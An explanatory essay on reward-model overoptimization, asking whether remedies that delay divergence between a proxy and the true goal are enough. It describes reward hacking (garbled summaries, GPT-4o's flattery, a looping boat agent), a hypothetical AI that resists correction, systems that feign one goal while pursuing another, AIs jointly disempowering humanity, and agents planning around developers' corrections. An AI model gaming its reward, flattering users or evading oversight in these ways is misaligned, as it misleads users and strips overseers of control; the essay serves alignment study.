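# Is it enough to delay the divergence between a proxy and the true goal?

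## Proxies, optimization pressure and what a delay is

Developers can't fully specify or directly measure what they want from an AI system, such as honest answers or useful summaries. They therefore train the system to score well on a measurable proxy for this true goal, such as the share of users who press a thumbs-up button or the score from a second model trained on human judgements. At first, the proxy score and performance on the true goal usually improve together. Under hard enough training, the proxy score tends to keep rising while performance on the true goal stalls or declines. Most known remedies delay this divergence without ruling it out, and researchers disagree about how valuable a delay is.

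### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In schools, for example, test scores track learning reasonably well while nobody acts on them, but a teacher whose standing depends on the scores can raise them without improving learning, by drilling test technique or changing the grades. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses similar school examples and defines a Goodhart effect as optimization that makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse.

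An AI example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Its training included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement, and the updated model flattered them, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began rolling it back within days.

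A proxy can be inexact without diverging from the true goal. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus independent random noise. Picking the outputs with the highest proxy scores then also favors those with lucky noise, so the true result falls short of the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, and it affects every inexact proxy. If goal and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, each point gained on the proxy brings, on average, half a point on the true goal, which therefore keeps rising as long as the proxy does. The damage comes from extremal Goodhart, where selection reaches outputs for which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the score keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In another variety, adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own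 goals works against the measure.

### How a reward model works

People cannot read and grade every output of a training run, so developers train a reward model to predict their verdicts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the recipe that later work built on. Paid labelers read a Reddit post with two summaries of it and picked the better one. From more than 64,000 such comparisons the team trained a model that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. Training adjusts the numbers so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts the human choice:

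probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring summary, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance. In the last step, a language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, to the references 43% of the time.

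The team then optimized harder against an earlier version of the reward model. Labelers judged the summaries better after light optimization but worse after heavier optimization, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The most heavily optimized summaries are barely English. In one, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" repairing a broken fridge, in another an employee "stubbornly postponees" replacing a work computer, and both trail off into "pls halp".

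*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts AI judges and automatic checkers among the proxies now in use, alongside reward models of this kind. Automatic checkers include unit tests for code and answer checks for mathematics. A checker that tests only the final answer gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same score.

### Measuring optimization pressure

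Optimization pressure is how hard training pushes a system towards high proxy scores. Researchers usually measure it by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the model it started as. ("Divergence" here means a distance between two probability distributions, not the divergence between a proxy and the true goal.) The calculation takes many outputs of the trained model, divides each one's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The unit is the nat, and an unchanged model scores zero. At one nat, the trained model's outputs are on (geometric) average 2.7 times as likely as they were under the starting model, and at six nats about 400 times.

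Best-of-n sampling makes the quantity concrete, because it needs no training at all. Draw n responses from a model, score them with the proxy and keep the top one. Now line up all possible responses from worst to best by proxy score, and let u, between 0 and 1, be a response's place in the line. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so the chance of landing near u has changed by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u), and for the best of n draws the average of log u is −1/n. Hence

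KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000, it gives about 10 nats. Once n is large, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws.

The formula assumes that no two draws are the same. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general the formula gives only an upper bound. For example, a model that answers only yes or no, with equal odds, can move at most 0.69 nats from its original distribution, but the formula's value grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The bound is close when repeats are unlikely, as with long texts.

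### The rise-and-fall curve

With a gauge for pressure, one can plot what happens to the true goal as pressure mounts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this first in a systematic way, and their curve is where most later work starts. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used its verdicts to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized against the proxies, and watched the gold score. It rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score R:

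- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward climbs at the start, and β sets how fast over-optimization reduces it. Under best-of-n, the peak lies at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. Halving β moves the peak to four times its old KL and doubles its height. Under reinforcement learning, the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Both formulas have a peak for any β above zero, so a remedy would have to reduce β to zero to remove it.

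Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, where the formula still held. β decreased smoothly as the proxy models got larger. They attribute the shortfall in α mostly to regressional noise and the downturn to extremal failure. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

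Later work has found the same curve elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much optimization pressure a given amount of comparison data can support. In its theory, the right KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data supports only about 2.3 more nats.

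### The remedies

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores developers combine, hoping that an output that exploits a flaw in one will score badly with the others. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in a proxy) but do not eliminate it.

Pessimistic scoring subtracts a penalty where the reward model is uncertain, so a strange output needs a much better score to win. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-n. Pessimistic scoring overlaps with ensembles, since disagreement among models is one sign of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the common ways of combining an ensemble's scores from a single pessimistic rule with an adjustable degree of caution. If two models score an output 3 and 1, the rule can return any value from the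 average, 2, to the lower score, 1, with more caution giving a lower result.

A limit on drift penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, usually in proportion to the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues included such a penalty partly to keep outputs similar to those the reward model had seen in training. Training methods for models that learn to reason at length have since loosened this limit. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for such models, drops the penalty on the grounds that they move far from the start anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it but periodically resets the reference point to a recent snapshot of the model, which limits drift between resets but not total drift.

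Developers can update a proxy instead of keeping it fixed. They collect new comparisons of the latest model's outputs, retrain the reward model on them and continue optimizing. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ask whether this resolves over-optimization, "merely postpones" it or sets up a recurring cycle. In their experiments, a little over-optimization remained after four rounds.

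### Delay and prevention

For a given model, proxy and optimization method, divergence begins at the lowest level of pressure beyond which further optimization still raises the proxy score but no longer raises the true reward. A remedy that delays divergence moves this point to a higher but still finite level of pressure. A remedy that prevents divergence ensures that no such point exists. Prevention is possible even with an imperfect proxy. If the proxy's only flaw were regressional noise, the true reward would always lag behind the score but would never start to fall.

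Experiments alone cannot distinguish delaying divergence from preventing it. If true reward is still rising when a run reaches 10 nats, the run shows only that any divergence comes after 10 nats. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives an example. A model trained against several AI evaluators at once had a smoother reward curve than with a single evaluator, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems improved. Someone who stopped training there might have concluded that using several evaluators prevents divergence. With longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell, as it had with one evaluator. Establishing prevention requires a theorem that covers every level of optimization pressure.

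Limits on drift fit these definitions a little awkwardly. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty on drift. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early. The true reward still peaked at the same distance, but the model did not move that far. Such a limit still counts as a delaying remedy, because the proxy remains as exploitable as before and the protection lasts only while developers keep the limit in place.

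### Three scales of delay

People who say that a remedy "buys time" may mean any of three quantities. The first is optimization pressure, measured in nats. The second is AI capability. A proxy and its remedies stop working at some level of capability, called the failure level, and a remedy may raise that level. The third is calendar time, the months or years before developers train a system that reaches the failure level. A remedy can increase one of these without increasing the others.

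How much extra optimization a given delay in KL represents depends on the method. Suppose a remedy moves the peak from 10 nats to 20. Under best-of-n sampling, an adversary would need about 22,000 times as many draws to reach the new peak. Under reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the same move would take about 40% more training. They advise against using KL to compare pressure across methods.

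It is harder to say whether a gain in nats carries over to more capable systems. The same experiments are somewhat encouraging, since policies (the models under training) of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, but those are only two sizes, both small by current standards. The paper also notes that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget. If a remedy moves the peak from 6 nats to 10 for today's model, but a successor finds a different flaw in the same proxy within 3, the measured gain was real but the failure level has not moved.

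Converting capability into calendar time requires a further assumption about the pace of development. A remedy that holds for one more generation of models delays divergence by a year if developers produce one generation a year, and by four months if they produce three. Developers may also use up the gain by training harder because the remedy lets them. Conversely, a company that postpones a training run for a year gains a year without making its proxy any more robust.

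A strong optimizer is a system that can find strategies its designers did not foresee. On one view, a remedy that only delays divergence is worthless against such a system, because the system will find whatever flaw the remedy leaves. On another view, the delay is valuable if better alignment methods, or AI systems that can help find them, arrive before the proxy and the true goal diverge.

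## The case that delay is worthless against a strong optimizer

The view that merely delaying the divergence is worthless comes from computer security, where people count a defense as broken if it holds only until someone clever attacks it. Its best-known advocate in AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He set it out in essays for MIRI and on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote most of the pages on AI alignment. He takes the term "security mindset" from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Engineers usually think about how to make a design work, but someone with the security mindset presumes that the design has a flaw and that something will look for it.

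Applied to proxies, the argument has four premises. A strong optimizer searches every strategy open to it, so it will find any flaw within its reach. When designers block one flaw, the optimizer moves to the most similar strategy still open. Success against today's systems is therefore weak evidence of success against a stronger optimizer. And the failure that matters may leave nobody able to try again. Yudkowsky concludes that a design that would do harm with unlimited power is already wrong, even if the harm is a long way off.

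### Search finds what chance would miss

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) uses a hypothetical program to distinguish hitting a bad input by accident from searching for one. The program accepts one kilobyte of input, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, of which only 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, the first bad one would turn up after roughly 10²²⁹¹ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Someone who understands the program may find one in a day. Any process that selects for unusual states can reach them, even without malice. If the program had no bad inputs, the attacker's intelligence would not matter.

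In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky gives an example without an adversary. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data better would do science and create art, since both reveal patterns. Both do score higher than doing nothing. But the AI would score highest by building devices that emit long strings of encrypted zeros, which look like noise, and then revealing the key, so that a huge amount of data compresses to almost nothing. The prediction that a proxy will produce science is much stronger than it looks, because it requires science to outscore everything else the system could do.

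The Arbital page also has a story about a builder who guards a password. He puts the machine in a fortress behind a door with twelve keys and proves that the program only ever answers "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer breaks the system by timing the answers. The program compares the guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. A password of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. With the timing trick, an attacker needs to try at most 26 letters in each of 20 positions, or 520 candidates, each repeated often enough to average out the noise. The cryptographer compares the fortress to a gate a hundred meters high in the middle of a desert, which an intruder can walk around however high it is. On this view, a bigger reward model doesn't stop a strong optimizer, because the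 optimizer can still find a way around it.

Stacking remedies may not help much either. MIRI's dialogue describes a password file locked with seven keys hidden in different places. If a thief had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each key, he would find all seven once in ten million attempts. But a thief who has learned to read the disk directly gets every key at once, and the odds return to roughly one in ten. An ensemble of reward models has the same weakness, because an output that exploits a bias shared by all the labelers will score well with every member. A better way to protect the password is to store only its hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The system scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so a thief who reads the whole disk still doesn't have the password.

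The words "within its reach" matter, though, because an optimizer's reach is limited. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* notes that even superintelligent systems are not omnipotent, and that the "adversary" exploiting a proxy may be a fairly stupid process such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step. A limit on drift also shrinks what training can reach. If the starting model shows some behavior with probability p, then a trained model that shows it nearly every time has moved at least log(1/p) nats. Under a limit of 10 nats, training can make a behavior routine only if the starting model already showed it about once in 22,000 attempts. The bad inputs in MIRI's example would be some 5,300 nats away from random input. But the same limit rules out equally rare good strategies, so developers who want results beyond the starting model's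 range have to loosen it. Many flaws are also common enough to find under a tight limit. In best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward peaked and then fell within 10 nats.

### Where is the adversary?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human comparisons, objected to the security analogy in comments on the Arbital page. He separates two problems. In the first, designers optimize a system for X and dislike the resulting world. In the second, they optimize for X and get a system that pursues some other goal, Y. Christiano finds it sensible to assume that a maximizer may maximize very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence. He also says that Yudkowsky never shows why the second problem resembles security.

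Yudkowsky replied that the second problem happens by default. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things and needed technical training even to understand what they had been selected for. He added that an advanced system with goal Y may pretend to pursue X, and that its designers then face the same difficulty as cryptographers, since fixing the holes they know about is no evidence that none remain.

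For reward models, the garbled summaries and GPT-4o's flattery are cases of Christiano's first problem, where the security argument requires only a strong search. The claim that a system will work against its own tests requires a further premise about what training produces. Christiano does not reject the security analogy altogether. According to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, he has elsewhere suggested that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa.

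Other critics think the argument is wrong to assume an adversary. A useful system does not have to be secure against an adversary that never arises, and developers can aim not to build one. The mathematics that governs how a network generalizes from its data does not change in response to a new defense, as hackers' methods do.

Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating an adversary. On the Arbital page, the first line of defense is an AI that does not want to hurt anyone, and he thinks security against a hostile superintelligence is probably unobtainable. He and these critics disagree about how hard it is to avoid creating the adversary, and in particular about whether the ordinary work of making AI useful is enough. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that it isn't. Designers rely on assumptions, such as that the training signal rewards only good behavior. Suppose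 they train a superhuman programmer, rewarding good code and penalizing the security holes they find. Sooner or later it writes a program with a hole they cannot see, the program gets full reward, and training has now rewarded holes of that kind. If the assumption is false, the designers would be better off with a weaker learner, and to that extent they are in conflict with the system they are building.

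The same essay cites an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Some populations became less fertile, as an observer might have hoped, or developed more slowly, but others ate more of their own eggs and larvae. This happened without anything trying to defeat Wade, because there were many ways to have few adults and selection favored whichever was available.

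This argument explains well where the pressure comes from. It is weaker as an argument that failure is likely, because it shows only that false assumptions are more dangerous when the learner is strong. The designers' assumptions could still be true, or close enough to true for the systems they build.

### A patch leads to the nearest open strategy

After a patch blocks one strategy, an optimizer turns to what Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy. His usual example is an AI that aims to make people happy and gradually becomes more capable. Its designers fix each problem by subtracting 100 points for the behavior they have just caught. The happiness scores in the table below are invented to show the mechanism.

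| Option that comes within reach | Happiness score | What the designers penalize |
|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes, run errands | 10 | Nothing |
| Give people heroin | 90 | Giving heroin |
| Give people cocaine | 88 | Giving any prohibited drug |
| Invent a drug that is on no list | 87 | Giving any mind-altering drug by force |
| Pay other people to give the drug | 85 | Any forced drugging, by anyone |
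| Advertise heroin so that people choose it | 80 | Persuading people to use drugs |
| Alter brains to produce their own opiates | 95 | Nothing, because the system can now resist changes |

After the first patch, heroin is worth 90 − 100 = −10 points, so the system goes back to errands, the best remaining option at 10 points. It seems fixed until it becomes capable enough to consider cocaine, which scores well for the same reason heroin did, because the penalty applied only to heroin. Each patch therefore produces a period of good behavior that the designers can easily mistake for a solution. By the last row, the system has become too capable for them to correct.

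The pattern occurs only when a system chooses actions by their results, the domain has too many options to list, and the designers lack a complete definition of what they want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because anyone who forbids one of its nine squares can check all the others for a substitute. Chess meets the second condition but fails the third, because checkmate has an exact definition and nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning. Tax law meets all three, and people respond to a closed loophole by looking for a similar one.

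One can accept all of this and conclude that designers should stop writing lists of exceptions. A modern reward model instead generalizes from examples, so a batch of comparisons that marks down heroin will probably lower the score of cocaine as well, and a single batch may cover several rows of the table. The retraining experiments by Wolf and colleagues give this objection some support.

But the model generalizes from what the labelers could see. When they mark down an answer that flatters clumsily, the model learns to avoid other clumsy flattery too. If subtler flattery looks to them like good advice, they prefer it, and the next round of training reinforces it. Retraining blocks far more strategies per patch than in Yudkowsky's illustration, but it blocks the ones that people recognize as bad, and a strong optimizer can by definition find others.

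### What a passed test shows

Cryptographers learned long ago to give little weight to a designer's failure to break his own cipher. As a student, Philip Zimmermann, who later created the encryption program PGP, devised a scheme he believed would defeat any government's intelligence agency. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks as an easy codebreaking exercise for homework. Added complexity can also make a cipher weaker. The German Enigma machine gained an extra wheel that sent each letter back through the other three. This multiplied the scrambling, but it also meant that no letter could ever stand for itself, which codebreakers found extremely useful. The Arbital page draws the lessons that an AI safety scheme should be presumed flawed until it has survived a sustained attack by other people, and that a simple scheme is better than an elaborate one because other people can analyze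 it.

A remedy for reward hacking is harder to test than a cipher, because the attack that matters will come from a system that does not exist yet. Developers can test a reward model only against the optimizers they have, whereas a cipher's designers can at least hire the best living cryptographers to try to break it.

Some people nevertheless draw strong conclusions from how current systems behave. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that some researchers now think the alignment problem is mostly solved. David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no more progress on alignment. But Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo program and that little of the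 evidence so far rules this out, as he writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

One objection to Yudkowsky comes from within computer security. Hackers have a norm called "POC or GTFO", where POC stands for proof of concept, under which nobody gets credit for finding a flaw until they have a working exploit. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends this norm to alignment researchers. It argues that people remember correct predictions of disaster and forget the wrong ones, and that attacks that look plausible on paper usually fail in practice because of some small technical detail.

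The post illustrates this with an imagined conversation in the 1980s. A partygoer who has vaguely heard of memory bugs warns the programmer of a network service. In one version, they discuss the problem in the abstract and settle on a defense against an attack that would not have worked. In another, the programmer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it, discovers that the original idea was wrong, and returns with an attack that works. An overlong password overwrites the address the program returns to, so that the program runs the attacker's code. They can now choose a defense against a real attack, and they block code from running in the region of memory that holds the attacker's code.

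The internet goes down in both versions of the story. In the second, a hacker gets around the new defense by stringing together pieces of code already in the program. The author acknowledges this and says the real remedy was to change the programming language or compiler so that such memory errors could not occur. So the story shows that a demonstration leads to better patches, but also that an attacker can still get past one.

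Another reply is that people can doubt a claim that no flaw exists without naming one, though anyone who does name a specific flaw should be able to demonstrate it. In 2006, cryptographers were already holding conferences on defenses against quantum computers, when the best demonstration of the relevant quantum algorithm had only factored the number 15. A commenter on the post also observed that nobody should want a proof of concept of a misaligned superintelligence, and suggested the milder rule that people without a demonstration admit they are unsure.

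The milder rule seems right to me, and both critics and defenders have reason to accept it, because the evidence is uneven. Security engineers treat an unexplained crash as a likely vulnerability because thousands of similar crashes have turned out to be exploitable. There is now a similar record for proxies, with more than enough demonstrated breaks to meet the demand for them. But that record is much weaker evidence of what a far stronger optimizer would do with the same flaws.

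### The failure that allows no second try

Engineers normally put up with flaws that testing missed, because they can fix the product after it fails. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a failure that nobody can fix afterward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this idea in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* and finds it hard to pin down. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who wrongly assumed it wasn't poisoned could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because the assumption is almost certainly true. People also get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practicing in similar but less dangerous situations. So the lack of a second try is alarming only if failure is fairly likely and the practice runs are a poor guide. The claims about search and testing have to establish both conditions.

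Carlsmith ties the critical try to the moment when AI systems could first disempower humanity if they chose to. He thinks people can and should prevent any single system from being able to do this alone, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. But the obvious way to restrain one powerful AI is to use other powerful AIs, and together they might be able to do what none could do alone, either by coordinating or by all seizing power at around the same time. He thinks it is much harder to avoid situations where AIs could disempower humanity together. He also notes that nobody may know when the critical moment has come.

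A critic can reply that developers will have aligned many systems before that moment and can apply what they learned to the critical try. Carlsmith agrees that developers can learn a great deal from lesser failures, provided they notice them and act. For a proxy, the lessons carry over only if weaker optimizers also find the flaw that a strong optimizer would exploit. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the designers learned about drugs from the heroin but learned nothing about altered brains.

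### Imagining the AI all-powerful

Yudkowsky turns the argument into a design rule in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016). The designer imagines that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If the result would be a catastrophe, the design has a bug, however unlikely such power may be. He compares such a design to a space probe whose software would crash if the planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the bug even if the planets weren't due to line up for a hundred years, because they would conclude that the code mishandles some general case.

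Suppose programmers plan to watch a system for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. The plan fails if a gain happens faster than they can react. A design that passes the test detects the gain automatically and stays suspended until someone approves it, so the speed of the gain doesn't matter. Similarly, a list of approved actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks strategies that nobody has thought of.

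Proxies do badly on this test. Under the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, the true reward eventually falls without limit, so a proxy still fails if a remedy only postpones the fall. But the test applies most directly to an agent that itself pursues the proxy. A model whose developers stopped training early may have picked up helpful habits without any drive to raise its score. In that case, the shape of the curve at extreme optimization pressure is weak evidence of what the model would do with extreme power.

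Yudkowsky rejects a safety case that depends on guesses about what an AI can do. He allows measures based on such guesses, like shielding the AI's hardware against radio signals, but only as fallbacks to a design that should be safe without them. "Worthless" is therefore a fair summary of his view only where delay is the main defense.

Christiano has two objections. Commenting on the test, he doubts that one part of a system made of many parts would become vastly more powerful than the others without anyone noticing. If designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap is safe, he sees little reason to plan for an unlimited one. Yudkowsky answered that the system should then measure the gap and shut down when it grows too wide. Christiano's second objection, on the page about the safety mindset, is about which problems to work on first. He would start with flaws that make a method unusable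 from the outset, for example by making AI a hundred times as expensive to run, and turn to the security mindset once researchers know which methods are workable. He adds that the arguments for the opposite order mostly depend on claims about future progress that he finds implausible, especially a very fast takeoff.

### The assumption about timing

The four premises imply that a proxy protected only by remedies that delay divergence fails at some level of optimization, and that this failure may be irreversible. They don't cover what will have happened by then, which Christiano's last remark points to.

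Suppose we could measure capability on a single scale, and a proxy fails at 40 without a remedy and at 60 with one. Suppose also that AI systems can do the missing alignment research once they reach some point on the scale, the research level. If the research level is 50, the remedy decides the outcome, because without it the proxy fails first. If it is 30, better methods arrive in time even without the remedy. If it is 80, the proxy fails too early with or without the remedy. Someone who calls every delay worthless against a strong optimizer is claiming that AI help with the research always arrives too late, as in the last case. They might argue that takeoff will be so fast that capability goes from 40 to 60 in almost no time, or that people could not check the alignment solutions that AI systems write.

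The dependence on timing is clearest in an argument that goes further and concludes that delay does harm. In *AI Safety* (2024), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk. The friend should refuse, because the chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. They argue that AI safety measures work like the chalk if a failure is sure to come, if later failures of more powerful systems are worse, and if the measures postpone the first failure.

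Let h be the harm if the first failure comes early, H the harm if it comes late, and q the chance that something better arrives during the delay and prevents the failure altogether. The expected harm with the remedy is (1 − q)H, so the remedy is worth having when q is greater than 1 − h/H. If the later failure would be ten times as bad, q has to exceed 90%. If the early failure would already be as bad as a failure can get, then h equals H and any chance of prevention is enough. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't apply in that case, although they doubt that harm from AI has a maximum. This makes it hard to combine their conclusion with Yudkowsky's premise of a failure that ends everything, because the worse the early failure is, the more a small chance of preventing it is worth.

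They set q at zero by assuming that failure is certain, and they defend this assumption with three arguments. First, safety depends on fallible people and devices. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, just as hitting a bullseye a tenth the size of the dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. Destruction doesn't require such precision. Third, they argue that if AI strengthens protection and destruction equally, chance will at some point put destruction ahead. These are serious reasons to doubt that developers could stay ahead of a growing danger forever, but they have less force if the delay only has to last until someone finds a method that prevents divergence.

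Yudkowsky would object to estimating q at all. In the MIRI dialogue he says that a designer shouldn't have to guess how fast an AI might improve, because the code should be safe at any speed. That is good advice for password storage, where a designer who doesn't want to rely on a file staying secret can use a hash. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the hash. On the Arbital page, the expert is asked how to build an operating system that stays unhackable for a century with the fate of the world at stake, and answers, "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." For AI, that means waiting to build strong optimizers until a safe design exists. Waiting is also a form of delay, and it helps only if someone uses the time to find the design.

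## The case that bought time can be enough

People who defend remedies that only delay the divergence usually accept that a strong enough optimizer would break any proxy now in use. But they argue that, until something better arrives, a proxy only has to withstand the systems developers actually train on it. They disagree about what the replacement will be and why it should arrive in time.

### A margin of error that shrinks

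The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell has presented a mathematical version of the claim that proxies fail badly. Suppose a person values several things and prefers more of each, but a robot's proxy counts only some of them. If the robot can trade off all the things the person values against one another within a limited budget, it will drive everything the proxy omits to its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on those things could have raised the score instead. For example, a recommendation algorithm that counts only advertising revenue and engagement would sacrifice the variety of its content and its users' well-being.

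The theorem is sound, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to dispute an assumption. The weakest assumption is that the robot can freely vary each thing people value. In the situations that are easy to reach, those things tend to move together. A restaurant with fresh ingredients, quick service and loyal customers is probably also clean. The more of these qualities an inspector checks, the harder it is for a restaurant to do well on those and badly on the rest.

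One reason is that an agent affects outcomes only through its actions, and it has fewer independent actions than there are outcomes to care about. Suppose each outcome is a weighted sum of the agent's actions. If there are two actions, two well-chosen measurements determine both of them, and therefore every other outcome. With a third action, the agent can usually make an unmeasured outcome worse without changing either measurement. If more capable agents have more actions available, greater capability weakens the link between the outcomes a proxy measures and those it leaves out.

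A proxy therefore has a margin of error, which is how wrong it can be while a system of a given capability still does roughly what people want. In the invented example below, a recommender fills ten slots. The true goal is engagement plus well-being. The proxy is engagement plus w times well-being, so the proxy is perfect when w = 1.

| Item | Engagement | Well-being | True value | A good article scores higher if |
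|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good article | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Dull article | 0 | 0 | 0 | w is above −1 |
| Outrage bait | 2 | −3 | −1 | w is above 0.25 |
| Manipulation tailored to the reader | 4 | −3 | 1 | w is above 0.75 |

A weak system that can offer only good or dull articles serves its users well even when the proxy gives no weight to well-being (w = 0). For the system to keep serving them well, w must exceed 0.25 once the system can find outrage bait, and 0.75 once it can manipulate each reader individually.

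But developers can also improve the proxy as capability grows. If they raise w from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.9 over these three generations, the recommender chooses good articles every time. If they reach only 0.7 in the third generation, the proxy still improves with each generation, but manipulation then scores 1.9 per slot against 1.7 for a good article, and the total true value falls from 20 to 10.

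The outcome depends on whether the proxy's error stays within the margin. Better ways of learning what people want, from their judgments or their behavior, reduce the error. Other remedies widen the margin, such as a penalty on large side effects, which keeps a system away from unusual situations where the things people value no longer occur together.

It isn't obvious how this race goes by default. Markets offer some evidence, because they optimize hard for profit and customer ratings. One example researchers have debated is the portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows air out of the house, drawing in warm air from outside and wasting some of the cooling. Many buyers never notice and rate it highly. If competition for ratings already produces goods that informed buyers would reject, the margin is probably narrow. The race also depends on whether people can judge finished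 work accurately, since a proxy learned from their judgments picks up their mistakes.

One reply is that favorable curves are a special case. The error can exceed the margin in more ways than it can stay inside it, so optimists have to explain why we should expect it to stay inside. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it is weak evidence about the odds, because developers can influence the curves. They can spend more on learning what people want, and they can hold back a system whose proxy looks poor.

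A more serious criticism is that the model considers only errors in the proxy. If training can produce a system with a goal other than the proxy, as Yudkowsky argued using the example of human evolution, even a perfect proxy might not be safe at high capability, and there would be no margin.

A delay should be more likely to be enough if AI capability grows in small steps. A commenter on *Sharp Left Turn discourse* argues that developers then gain experience with each generation of models and can add whatever they find missing to the next one's training data or written specification. The commenter warns that AI self-improvement, especially without human involvement, could undermine this argument.

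### The capability level at which patching fails

Much of this experience comes from what Steven Byrnes calls the usual agent debugging loop in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Developers run an agent, see it do something they don't want, and change the reward or the environment. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of following the course. Its developers could reward it for passing waypoints.

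Byrnes expects this loop to keep working for quite a while, then fail irreversibly once an agent is good enough at planning to treat its developers' corrections as another obstacle to plan around. He compares this to packing a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. His argument is about future agents that get nearly all their behavior from reinforcement learning. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, and he considers their apparent kindness some evidence of real kindness.

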